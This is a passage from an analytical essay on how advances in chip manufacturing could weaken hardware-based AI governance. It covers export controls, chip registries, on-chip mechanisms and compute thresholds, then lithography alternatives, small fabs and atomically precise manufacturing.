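# How advanced manufacturing could change the feasibility of hardware-based controls on AI

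## What hardware-based controls on AI depend on

Hardware-based controls on AI are rules or devices that govern AI through the chips it runs on, the machines that make those chips or the sites that house the chips. They include export bans on AI chips and proposals to register the chips, track them or build limits into them. Nearly all of these measures assume that only a handful of companies can make an advanced AI chip, so a government that can influence those companies can also influence everyone who wants a chip. That assumption would fail if many people could make the chips.

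*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. One possible route it identifies is a new way of making AI chips that does not need today's enormous factories. Barnett calls this speculative and unlikely in the near term, because new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. That judgement is about how soon the change might come, and it leaves open how much of the present system would survive it.

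### From chip design to data centre

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI systems. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. The term can refer to a rate (FLOP per second) or a total (FLOP). Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual reference point, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so one H100 running at full speed for a day performs nearly 10^20 FLOP.

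An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights until the results improve. Running the trained model, called inference, takes far less hardware. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, by Barnett's figures, but a cluster of a few chips can run a copy. Most proposed controls therefore target training. The finished weights are a computer file, about a terabyte for the largest openly released models, and anyone who has the file and a few chips can run the model.

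Many companies are involved in making AI chips. A design company such as Nvidia designs the circuit, and a chip factory, or fab, builds it on a silicon disc called a wafer. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The most demanding step is lithography, in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The fab then etches the pattern in and repeats the process for each layer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies the processor with data, and packaging plants join processor and memory into one unit. Operators then install thousands of these units in data centres, with the networking, cooling and power they need.

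### The present scale

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimated early in 2026 that the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and was doubling about every seven months. If that pace has held, the stock would now be roughly 50 million.

Nvidia's H100 draws up to 700 watts. The B200, from the next generation, Blackwell, draws about 1,000 watts and has a little over twice the computing power. The B200 sells for roughly $30,000 to $40,000, but Epoch AI estimates that it costs around $6,400 to produce, so most of today's price reflects scarcity and Nvidia's market position.

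The largest training run in Epoch AI's published estimates is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers seldom disclose such figures, so later models may well have used more. Chips typically run at about 40 per cent of their rated speed during training. At that rate, a run of this size would take 100,000 H100s nearly five months, and the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts. The whole stock of 15 million would finish in about a day if it could work on one job. A frontier training run is a huge undertaking for any one company but uses a small fraction of the world's chip capacity, which matters for any control that must find missing chips.

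### Why compute can be governed at all

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through compute. It compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to an AI system, and finds that only compute scores high on four properties that make an input possible to govern.

Compute is detectable because large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that may cover several football fields and draw power on an industrial scale. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip busy with one user's work also cannot do another's at the same time. Information has neither feature, and the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s (Sastry et al.). Compute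 is also quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Its supply chain is concentrated, with one dominant designer, one dominant manufacturer and one maker of EUV machines.

Some of these properties are more secure than others. Quantifiability is close to a physical fact, because a chip of known design has a maximum speed no matter who made it. That would remain true in a world with ten thousand chip factories, although someone must find a chip before measuring it.

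Chips are excludable because they are physical objects that can be locked up. But locking up a chip excludes only people who cannot get another, so excludability is useful as a policy tool only while chips are scarce.

Detectability is even more mixed. Computation takes energy and gives off heat, and no manufacturing method will change that. But today's chips use far more energy than physics requires, so the enormous buildings and power lines reflect the current state of engineering. Sastry and colleagues concede that even now an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, and that finding the building does not reveal which models are running there.

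The last property, concentration, depends entirely on how the industry is organized today. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so their sole supplier is hard to challenge, but no physical law prevents others from making them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the supply chain could change, and the governability of compute with it. They also describe concentration as a key factor that strengthens the other three properties. Concentration is the property most exposed to new manufacturing technology, and if they are right, reducing it would weaken the others too.

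### The controls and where they stand

Export controls are the most developed of the five types of control considered here. They bar companies from selling listed goods to certain destinations without a licence. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips since October 2022, with related restrictions on chipmaking tools. They work only if the few manufacturers are under the jurisdiction of cooperating governments and the excluded buyer has no other source of comparable chips. Officials also need to know where the goods go after the sale, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the controls themselves do not provide this information.

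The US has both tightened and loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has the H100's computing power and more memory, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

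Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. In a year of steady training, 750 H100s would deliver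 just under 10^25 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the Grok 4 estimate. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the government never enforced.

Congress may go further. In early December 2026, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* by Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland says the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe a version with a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, so the ban's length depends on the final wording. The Match Act would tighten controls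 on chipmaking tools and require ASML to get US permission to service restricted machines it has already sold. The Chip Security Act concerns the location of chips after export.

Such a law would be easier to enforce with a registry, a record of who owns each AI chip and where it is, kept from the factory onwards. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the readiness of several dozen measures and sees no technical obstacle to tracking chips through manufacturers and distributors. A registry needs a complete list of fabs and honest figures for their output, because nobody would know to look for a chip that was never recorded. There is no international registry today, but some pieces of one are appearing. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), US-based companies that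 receive chips in the five newly licensed countries are exempt from the licence requirement but must report monthly. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Chips already sold are harder to track. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, and that states may refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centres.

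On-chip mechanisms build the control into the chip itself. They range from a function that reports the chip's location to one that stops the chip working without a valid licence. They require the manufacturer's cooperation, enough tamper resistance that an owner cannot simply switch them off, and a market in which chips without the mechanism are hard to get.

Location reporting already exists in a limited form. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence as a software agent on the customer's servers that sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On Blackwell chips and their successors, Vera Rubin, a cryptographic check also confirms that the hardware is genuine. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips,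 based outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. That is probably well under one per cent of the world's stock. Nvidia has not said how it will verify locations during audits. The tool goes beyond what existed when Barnett, Scher and Abecassis rated hardware-based location tracking as lacking even working prototypes, but an agent that the customer installs falls far short of a device designed to resist that customer.

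The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of chip tracking. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The term includes software, firmware, hardware and periodic on-site inspections, though Rehman objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that they could comply; Nvidia has not confirmed this. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays his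 account, the Act would let officials learn where a chip is but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could operate.

No one has yet built a mechanism of that kind that would hold up against a determined owner. The H100 does contain counters that record its operations, but engineers added them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware. One proposed design would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, taking up less than one per cent of its area. Each block could halt essential circuits unless it detected a valid licence. According to Ansari, on-chip metering still needs years of research and development before it could be widespread.

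Even a perfect mechanism would depend on oversight of the factories that make the chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study a design in which a small secure processor supervises the AI chip. They conclude that it would need supervised production and a registry of fabs, chips and data centres. They calculate that closely testing one finished device in a thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of exposing a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Such testing covers only devices from production lines that inspectors know about, and Aarne and Petrie list the secret manufacture of powerful chips without the mechanism among the ways to defeat the system.

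Compute thresholds apply to the model rather than the chip. Under the European Union's AI Act, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The estimate for Grok 4 is fifty times that threshold. The United States introduced reporting duties tied to training compute in October 2023, but the Trump administration revoked the order behind them in January 2025. Thresholds depend on dangerous models being expensive to train, which becomes less true as software improves. They also depend on someone knowing how much compute a developer used. At present that information comes from the developer, and Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking it. The EU threshold therefore works for companies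 that are willing to report or too conspicuous to hide.

In the regime that Barnett and colleagues analyse, governments would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into supervised sites, verify that no one conducts prohibited training there, and track chip production to ensure that new chips go only to those sites. No such regime exists, but some of the tools do. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing, and Ansari cites software that recognises AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy. Those results come from cooperative settings, and no one has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to periodic inspections, but they expect that gathering the chips into declared sites would take significant effort. Supervision would be useful only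 if the chips remaining elsewhere were too few for significant prohibited training.

All five types therefore depend, to different degrees, on something that only concentrated production now provides. An export ban fails if the buyer can make the goods. The EU threshold could remain in law for decades after chipmaking had spread, but it would constrain only the developers who chose to comply.

Three changes in manufacturing could end that concentration. Rival lithography would let chipmakers print fine patterns without ASML's EUV machines, though they would still need the rest of the fab and its suppliers. Companies are building such machines now but have yet to prove their claims in mass production. Small fabs would reduce the size and cost of the factory so that many more firms and countries could own one. Real projects are under way, but they also have much left to demonstrate. Nanofactories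 would assemble chips, and copies of themselves, with nearly every atom in its specified place. They could remove the need for fabs altogether, but no one has built one, and scientists dispute whether anyone could.

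## New lithography and smaller chip factories

An advanced fab contains hundreds of specialised machines, and governments have aimed their strictest export controls at one kind, the lithography machines that print circuit patterns. Some companies want to print equally fine patterns without ASML's machines, and others want to shrink the whole factory. The effect of either change would depend on what lithography machines do and what else a chipmaker has to buy.

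### How an EUV machine prints a chip

A chip is a stack of dozens of patterned layers. For each layer the fab needs a photomask, a plate that carries that layer's pattern. The lithography machine illuminates the mask and focuses a reduced image of it onto the wafer. How fine the lines can be depends on the wavelength of the light:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, use light of 193 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The best of them, immersion machines, put a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35 and gives a limit of about 36 nm. A standard EUV machine uses light of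 13.5 nm at an NA of 0.33, which gives a limit of about 10 nm, though in practice fabs reach about 14 nm.

EUV light is hard to make. ASML's machines make it by firing lasers at droplets of tin (Dina 2026, *xLight EUV bet*). About 50,000 droplets a second cross a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse flattens each one, and a strong pulse then turns it into plasma so hot that it emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors, including the mask, instead of passing through lenses. Each mirror reflects about 70 per cent of the light, so after a dozen reflections only 1 to 2 per cent (0.7^12) is left to print the wafer.

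That remnant falls on a coating of photoresist and changes its chemistry. The machine prints one rectangle, moves the wafer and prints the next until it has covered the whole wafer. A liquid then dissolves part of the resist, and an etching machine cuts the uncovered pattern into the material below. The next layer has to line up almost perfectly with this one. ASML's latest EUV machines can align successive layers to within about 0.9 nm, even when different machines print them, according to *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

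Patel and colleagues trace much of the basic intellectual property behind ASML's EUV machines to American national laboratories and an industry consortium called EUV LLC. ASML won the license, partly by buying an American lithography firm, and then spent two decades making the technology work in factories. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV machine to market. A newcomer would have to match the light source, mirrors, moving stages and alignment all at once, and then find a customer willing to take the risk. One EUV machine costs about $225 million and can contribute to more than $650 million worth of wafers in a year, so a fab that already has a working machine has little reason to try a newcomer's.

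A decision by one government can therefore determine who gets the machines. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. The United States also has influence because the machines contain American technology. Governments can also exert influence after a sale, because the machines need constant servicing by ASML.

### How Chinese fabs do without EUV

Chinese fabs can still make advanced chips with immersion machines by printing a layer in several passes. In the simplest method, the fab splits a dense pattern between two masks. It prints and etches every second line, then coats the wafer again and prints and etches the lines in between. In another method, the fab prints a set of lines, covers them with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines, which leaves two film walls for each one,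 or four if it repeats the process.

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses its DUV machines in this way to make AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, from early December 2026, cites an industry estimate that only about 40 per cent of the chips on such a wafer work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. By these figures, which come from insiders and are not published yields, a wafer with room for 60 large chips would yield roughly 24 working chips instead of 48. If a critical layer also needs three exposures where EUV needs one, the fab makes six times as many exposures of that layer for every working chip. Each pass also adds etching and cleaning steps and another chance of misalignment, which partly explains the low yield.

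A state that wants the chips badly enough can pay that price, but it cannot keep shrinking the features. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers can shrink them no further with their current tools.

The method also leaves China dependent on ASML, which makes most of the world's DUV machines. By one estimate, Chinese fabs now have at least 340 of them, more than double the number at the end of 2023. China has no domestic equivalent in volume production. The Shanghai company SMEE has built an immersion machine, but *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* (Tom's Hardware, spring 2026) reported that nobody had confirmed its use in production.

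### The Match Act and the dispute over tool controls

The Match Act targets this dependence. The version introduced in April 2026 would have banned sales of immersion lithography and cryogenic etching tools to any buyer in China, according to *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office. It would also have required officials to presume against granting any licence to supply or service fabs belonging to five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC). Lawmakers have since dropped cryogenic etching from the nationwide ban.

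The bill depends on allies because Dutch and Japanese companies make most of the machines. The April text gave the Commerce Department 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with allied governments, though Hindustan Times now reports a grace period of eight months. If the talks failed, the United States would apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. The Dutch government and the European Commission want Congress to drop the bill.

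By 4 December 2026, every lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to it, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill it is to be part of. The servicing clause had been softened by then, and only required US permission for ASML's staff to work on restricted machines already in China. Eastland reports that earlier drafts would have banned this work outright.

Much of the argument over the bill is about that clause. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argued in April that ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written before the change, explains that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines and swap parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this support. ChinaTalk is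 doubtful, because most of those engineers are Chinese and live in China, so the fabs could hire them. Spare parts would be harder to replace than engineers. A DUV machine regularly needs new laser components, which come from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or from Japan's Gigaphoton, and the bill does not make clear whether those companies could keep supplying them. A Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to take over.

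Opponents also say that the controls speed up the growth of the industry they are meant to hold back. Bernstein estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. Hindustan Times adds that China supplied 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which helps pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead. It also quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects that if servicing ended, the machines would go to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese toolmaker that could take them apart and study their data.

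Local suppliers' share rose while controls were tightening, but this is limited evidence that the controls caused the rise, because Beijing was subsidising its toolmakers well before 2022. The gains are also uneven. ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition tools to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, and lithography well behind. A ban on new immersion lithography machines would therefore block the tools China is least able to replace. The ban would limit Chinese output of AI chips for most of the next decade if a good domestic machine is ten years away, but if one is only three years away, the main effect would be lost revenue for ASML. There is stronger evidence that slow-moving controls encourage stockpiling. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. A law that gives allies several more months to comply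 would also give Chinese buyers more time to stockpile.

China is also developing its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. The prototype filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Patel and colleagues describe several other Chinese teams working on accelerator light sources and X-ray lithography. A working Chinese EUV machine would weaken tool controls more than any other development in this section, because the US and Dutch governments could not restrict who bought it.

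### Rival ways to print fine patterns

The least radical of the Western projects keeps ASML's machine but replaces its light source. xLight, an American start-up with US government backing, is building a free-electron laser, in which a particle accelerator brings electrons close to the speed of light and rows of magnets make them swerve from side to side, so that they emit intense light. One such laser outside the fab could supply up to 20 EUV machines. When Patel and colleagues wrote in October 2025, xLight was still building its first prototype and had not exposed a wafer. They expected only a moderate gain even if it worked, because the speed of the moving stages and the heating of the mirrors would soon become the limit. Dina reported in June 2026 that xLight was in talks to raise $350 million and claims it can reach wavelengths as short as 2 nm. But the mirrors in today's machines reflect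 only a narrow band around 13.5 nm, so shorter wavelengths would need new optics. At any of these wavelengths, the customer would still need a lithography machine, which at present would have to come from ASML.

Inversion, another American start-up, wants to make the accelerator far smaller. It proposes to send a laser pulse through plasma, where electrons can ride the pulse's wake and gain energy over centimetres instead of many metres. Physicists have accelerated electrons this way in laboratories for years, but Inversion has not yet shown publicly that it can turn the technique into a light source steady enough to run day and night in a fab.

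Substrate, a San Francisco company, has shown the most results and made the strongest claims. Its machine uses X-rays from a particle accelerator, at wavelengths shorter than EUV. Researchers at MIT made working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. In October 2025 Substrate released images of lines 12 nm wide and contact holes 30 nm apart, all printed in a single exposure. It said its machine would match ASML's newest generation, the high-NA EUV machines that cost around $400 million each, and could print each layer of a 2 nm-class chip in a single pass.

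Patel and colleagues checked each of these claims. SemiAnalysis has worked with Substrate since 2022, but they say that the people who did this assessment had no access to Substrate's confidential information. They found the images impressive, but noted that the lines were 36 nm apart from centre to centre, while the most advanced chips need 20 to 22 nm, and that layers could be misaligned by up to 1.6 nm, which is too much for the most critical ones. The claimed variation in line width across a wafer, 0.25 nm, was smaller than the industry can normally measure. Their industry contacts believed that the machine was real, which is some support, but no independent laboratory has published a test of it. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, was openly incredulous that a company with no product for sale had received so much attention because of $100 million in funding.

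Some physical effects make X-ray lithography harder. A photon's energy rises as its wavelength falls, from 92 electronvolts at 13.5 nm to about 190 at 6.5 nm. The same dose of energy then arrives in about half as many photons, and random variation in where they land grows by a factor of about 1.4. Some contact holes receive too few photons and never open. Each absorbed photon also releases electrons that travel through the resist and blur the image, and X-rays that pass through the resist can damage the transistors below. 莊 reports in *挑戰台積電與ASML！美國新創Substrate押注X射線微影、技術成本僅High-NA EUV十分之一*, an article from the Taiwanese financial press, that Substrate cannot use the resists, masks and optics developed for EUV and must develop its own.

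Estimates of the timing vary. Patel and colleagues give the end of the decade as the best case, with the first customer designs in 2028. 莊 reports that experts expect at least five years. In *Could X-ray lithography disrupt the economics of advanced chip manufacturing?*, Howells (2026) thinks it could take ten or more, as EUV did. Accounts also differ on the size of the machine. Howells describes a compact accelerator inside it, while Patel and colleagues describe a light source roughly the size of an entire fab. Only a compact light source could fit in a small factory. Substrate plans to use its machines in its own American fabs, in competition with TSMC, rather than sell them.

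Lace, a Norwegian start-up that grew out of research at the University of Bergen, would use a beam of helium atoms instead of light, directing it through a mask full of tiny holes. Atoms also behave as waves, with a wavelength of around a tenth of a nanometre or less, so diffraction hardly limits how fine the pattern can be. The atoms carry extra internal energy, about 20 electronvolts each, and release it when they reach the resist. In 2019 Bodil Holst, who later co-founded the company, and two colleagues calculated that such masks could produce nanometre-scale patterns. It is a long way from that calculation to printing whole wafers, with many aligned layers, at a useful speed.

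Nanoimprint lithography works like a stamp. The machine presses a patterned template into liquid resist, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. The process needs no complicated optics, and the detail of the template determines how fine the print can be. But the template has to carry the pattern at full size, and it wears out because it touches the wafer with every print. Any speck of dirt on it also causes a defect in every copy. Canon began selling a nanoimprint machine in October 2023 and said that it could print 14 nm lines, fine enough for 5 nm-class chips. In 2024 it delivered one to a research consortium in Texas. Chipmakers have tested nanoimprint mostly for memory, which has spare cells and so can tolerate some defects. No major producer of AI processors relies on it.

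In June 2026, the Chinese company Prinano said it had validated mass production of photonic chips by nanoimprint on 8-inch wafers, without any DUV machine and at a tenth of the cost. Photonic chips guide light for uses such as optical communication and sensing. Their channels are typically hundreds of nanometres wide, far coarser than the wiring of an AI processor. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, traces the claim to the company's own social media post and notes continuing doubts about volumes, yields and any use beyond photonics.

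### Shrinking the factory

Other start-ups are trying to build fabs that a university or small company could afford, rather than compete at the frontier. One of them, Atomic Semi, which renamed itself Fab2 in 2026, was founded by Jim Keller, who helped design processors at AMD and Apple, and Sam Zeloof, who made chips in his parents' garage as a teenager. Tom's Hardware's *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* reports that Fab2 builds every tool itself, including the pumps and valves, in a Texas factory that makes small fabs.

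Fab2 prints with an electron beam, which draws the pattern directly on the wafer without a mask. MForum.ru's *Fab2* (2026) points out that drawing one layer of even a small chip can take longer than an EUV machine needs for a whole wafer. By a rough calculation, one layer of an H100, a chip of about 8 square centimetres, would take about 11 hours. The writing time is the dose of charge per unit area, times the area, divided by the beam current. The estimate assumes a dose of 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre over half the chip and a beam of 10 nanoamperes, which are typical single-beam values, not Fab2's own. An EUV machine exposes around 200 wafers an hour, each with about 60 such chips, so it is more than 100,000 times faster. Mask makers have machines with hundreds of thousands of parallel beams, but these are large and expensive and still take hours per mask. MForum.ru concludes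 that Fab2's products suit prototypes and sometimes small series. Fab2's customers would pay to get a test chip in hours or days instead of months.

InchFab sells production lines about the size of a shipping container. The company prices them at $5 million to $15 million, according to TechRadar's *'Just imagine what could get done'*. They use wafers about four inches across, which would fit only a handful of H100-sized chips. Mitchell Hsing, one of the founders, says lithography is the main limit on both feature size and speed. He also says InchFab can often compete on price with older 8-inch fabs for specialised industrial and aerospace parts. This seems believable, since such customers order few chips and do not need the finest features.

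Japan's Minimal Fab goes further. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology developed it with a group of toolmakers, and companies already sell the machines. Each machine is about 30 centimetres wide and handles a wafer half an inch across. One H100 chip has more than six times the area of that wafer. The wafer moves between machines in a sealed capsule, so the building needs no clean room. The features are around 500 nm or larger, which is good enough for sensors and simple control circuits.

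None of these factories is close to making an AI accelerator. The finest wires in an H100 are roughly 15 nm wide, while MForum.ru puts the best resolution achieved in Zeloof's garage at about 300 nm. At that resolution, every feature would be 20 times larger in each direction, and the same circuit would take up 400 times the area, or about a third of a square metre. It would also be much slower and use far more power. To copy a finer process, a small fab would need a machine that prints finer features much faster, and nobody yet makes one that is also small and cheap.

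### What cheaper lithography would save

Substrate says it aims to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to less than $10,000 by the end of the decade, according to *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* (van Gerven, 2025). Cheaper lithography cannot do that alone. Patel and colleagues modelled a 5 nm-class process under the assumptions most favourable to Substrate, whose machine might cost about $40 million instead of $400 million, and found that the wafer became 25 per cent cheaper. They did not publish lithography's share of the wafer's cost, but if a tenfold cut in lithography costs saves 25 per cent, that implies a share of about 28 per cent (0.9 × 28 ≈ 25). A $100,000 wafer would then cost $75,000, or $72,000 if lithography were free.

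The effect on a finished AI chip is even smaller, because the processor's wafer is only one of its costs. The table shows how a 25 per cent cheaper wafer would affect Nvidia's B200 if Nvidia passed on the whole saving, using Epoch AI's production cost figure of $6,400 and a price of $35,000.

| Processor wafer's share of production cost | Saving per chip | Fall in production cost | Fall in price |
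|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $400 | 6% | 1% |
| 50% | $800 | 13% | 2% |
| 100% (an impossible upper limit) | $1,600 | 25% | 5% |

A new chipmaker could still lower prices a lot by selling near cost, which would save buyers far more than any lithography machine could. But it would first have to produce the chip, which requires several other scarce inputs.

High-bandwidth memory comes almost entirely from three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make it in their own large fabs. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging. Japanese companies supply most of the best photoresist. Masks are a particular problem for small producers, because a set for one advanced design costs up to $30 million (Rojas 2026, *A single stack of glass plates for one advanced chip design*). At that price, masks add $30 to the cost of each chip in a run of a million, but $30,000 in a run of a thousand, which is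 nearly the price of a B200.

Process knowledge may be the hardest of all to obtain. Patel and colleagues list steps that better lithography would not make easier, such as etching trenches ten times as deep as they are wide, or removing one material without touching the one beside it. Heating the wafer distorts it slightly, so a perfectly printed layer can still be misaligned with the one below. TSMC has spent decades learning to manage such problems across dozens of factories. Intel has had money, ASML's machines and half a century of experience, but Patel and colleagues judge that it has not delivered a competitive leading-edge process in the last decade.

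### One more chipmaker or hundreds

If Substrate succeeds, it will probably become one more large chipmaker. It would own a few big fabs in the United States, buy memory from the same three suppliers and answer to the US government, so a registry of chip factories would need only a few new entries. If xLight succeeds, its technology would let existing fabs produce more. China's EUV programme could have more serious consequences, because it could create a complete supply chain outside American and allied control. Export controls would then lose most of their effect against China and anyone China chose to sell to. Even so, few organisations would be able to make advanced AI chips, and the Chinese government could regulate its own fabs if it wanted to. An agreement between a few governments could still cover nearly all production.

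Small-fab companies want to see hundreds of small fabs, which would make chip production much harder to govern. But their machines make chips that are no use for training frontier models, and the lithography that could make better ones is being developed for large factories with large particle accelerators. For small fabs to make frontier training chips, someone would need to build a small machine that prints lines of about 15 nm without a $30 million set of masks, and does it thousands of times faster than a single electron beam. The fabs would also need etching, deposition and packaging tools of similar size and quality, and a source of memory. Substrate could change part of this if it decided to sell a compact machine to any buyer. Patel and colleagues consider that possibility mainly as a threat to ASML, and the buyers would probably be companies that could already afford the rest of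 an advanced fab.

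## Building with atomic precision: the proposal and the evidence

Every machine described so far makes a chip by printing patterns on a wafer and etching material away. Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would instead join molecules into a product in which every, or nearly every, atom is in its specified place. The American engineer Eric Drexler outlined the idea in 1981 and worked out its physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Several laboratories can now place or remove single atoms, but scientists disagree about how strongly this supports Drexler's proposal.

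### What counts as APM

The word "nanotechnology" now usually refers to materials and devices with parts about 1 to 100 nm across. It includes carbon nanotubes, folded DNA and the microscopes that can move atoms, none of which is APM. In *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), interview notes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Drexler describes something narrower: arrays of nanoscale devices that guide reactive molecules into position, turning cheap chemicals into a very wide range of products. Nanotechnology funding is therefore not necessarily funding for APM. In its own review of the field, Open Philanthropy found that the US government's nanotechnology programme had more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 federal budget but no focused effort towards APM.

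APM also could not make everything, although Drexler is partly responsible for the impression that it could. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined tiny mobile "assemblers", used the phrase "universal assembler" in a heading, and wrote that they could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". He also wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist, and he told Open Philanthropy that APM does not include a device that can make any possible object. The machinery in *Nanosystems* works like a factory, with a smaller range of inputs and products than the assemblers. An argument that refutes the universal assembler may therefore not refute the later proposal.

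Even the later proposal's claims vary widely in strength, and they fall into three grades. Core APM means any system of nanoscale, atomically precise machines that mechanically assembles small molecules into useful, atomically precise products. Complex APM adds very stiff parts, operation in a vacuum, many operations per second, and a series of increasingly large assembly machines that can make products at least a metre across. Its machines and products need only be mostly atomically precise. Consequential APM is complex APM that makes a wide range of very high-performance products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, and in which each kilogram of machinery produces a kilogram of products in three days or less.

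Core APM is certainly possible, because living cells contain it. The ribosome, a molecular machine about 20 to 30 nm across, joins amino acids into proteins in an exact order. The two higher grades have no example in nature, but they are the ones that matter for controls on AI chips. A machine that took a year and a large sum of money to make one processor would not undermine an export ban.

### From feedstock to finished object

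Drexler's mature version of APM is a nanofactory, desktop-sized or larger, that works without liquid. It would take in small molecules made of common elements such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Nanoscale devices inside would bind the required molecules, turn them to a known orientation and attach them to tool tips, which are rigid molecules with a reactive group at the end.

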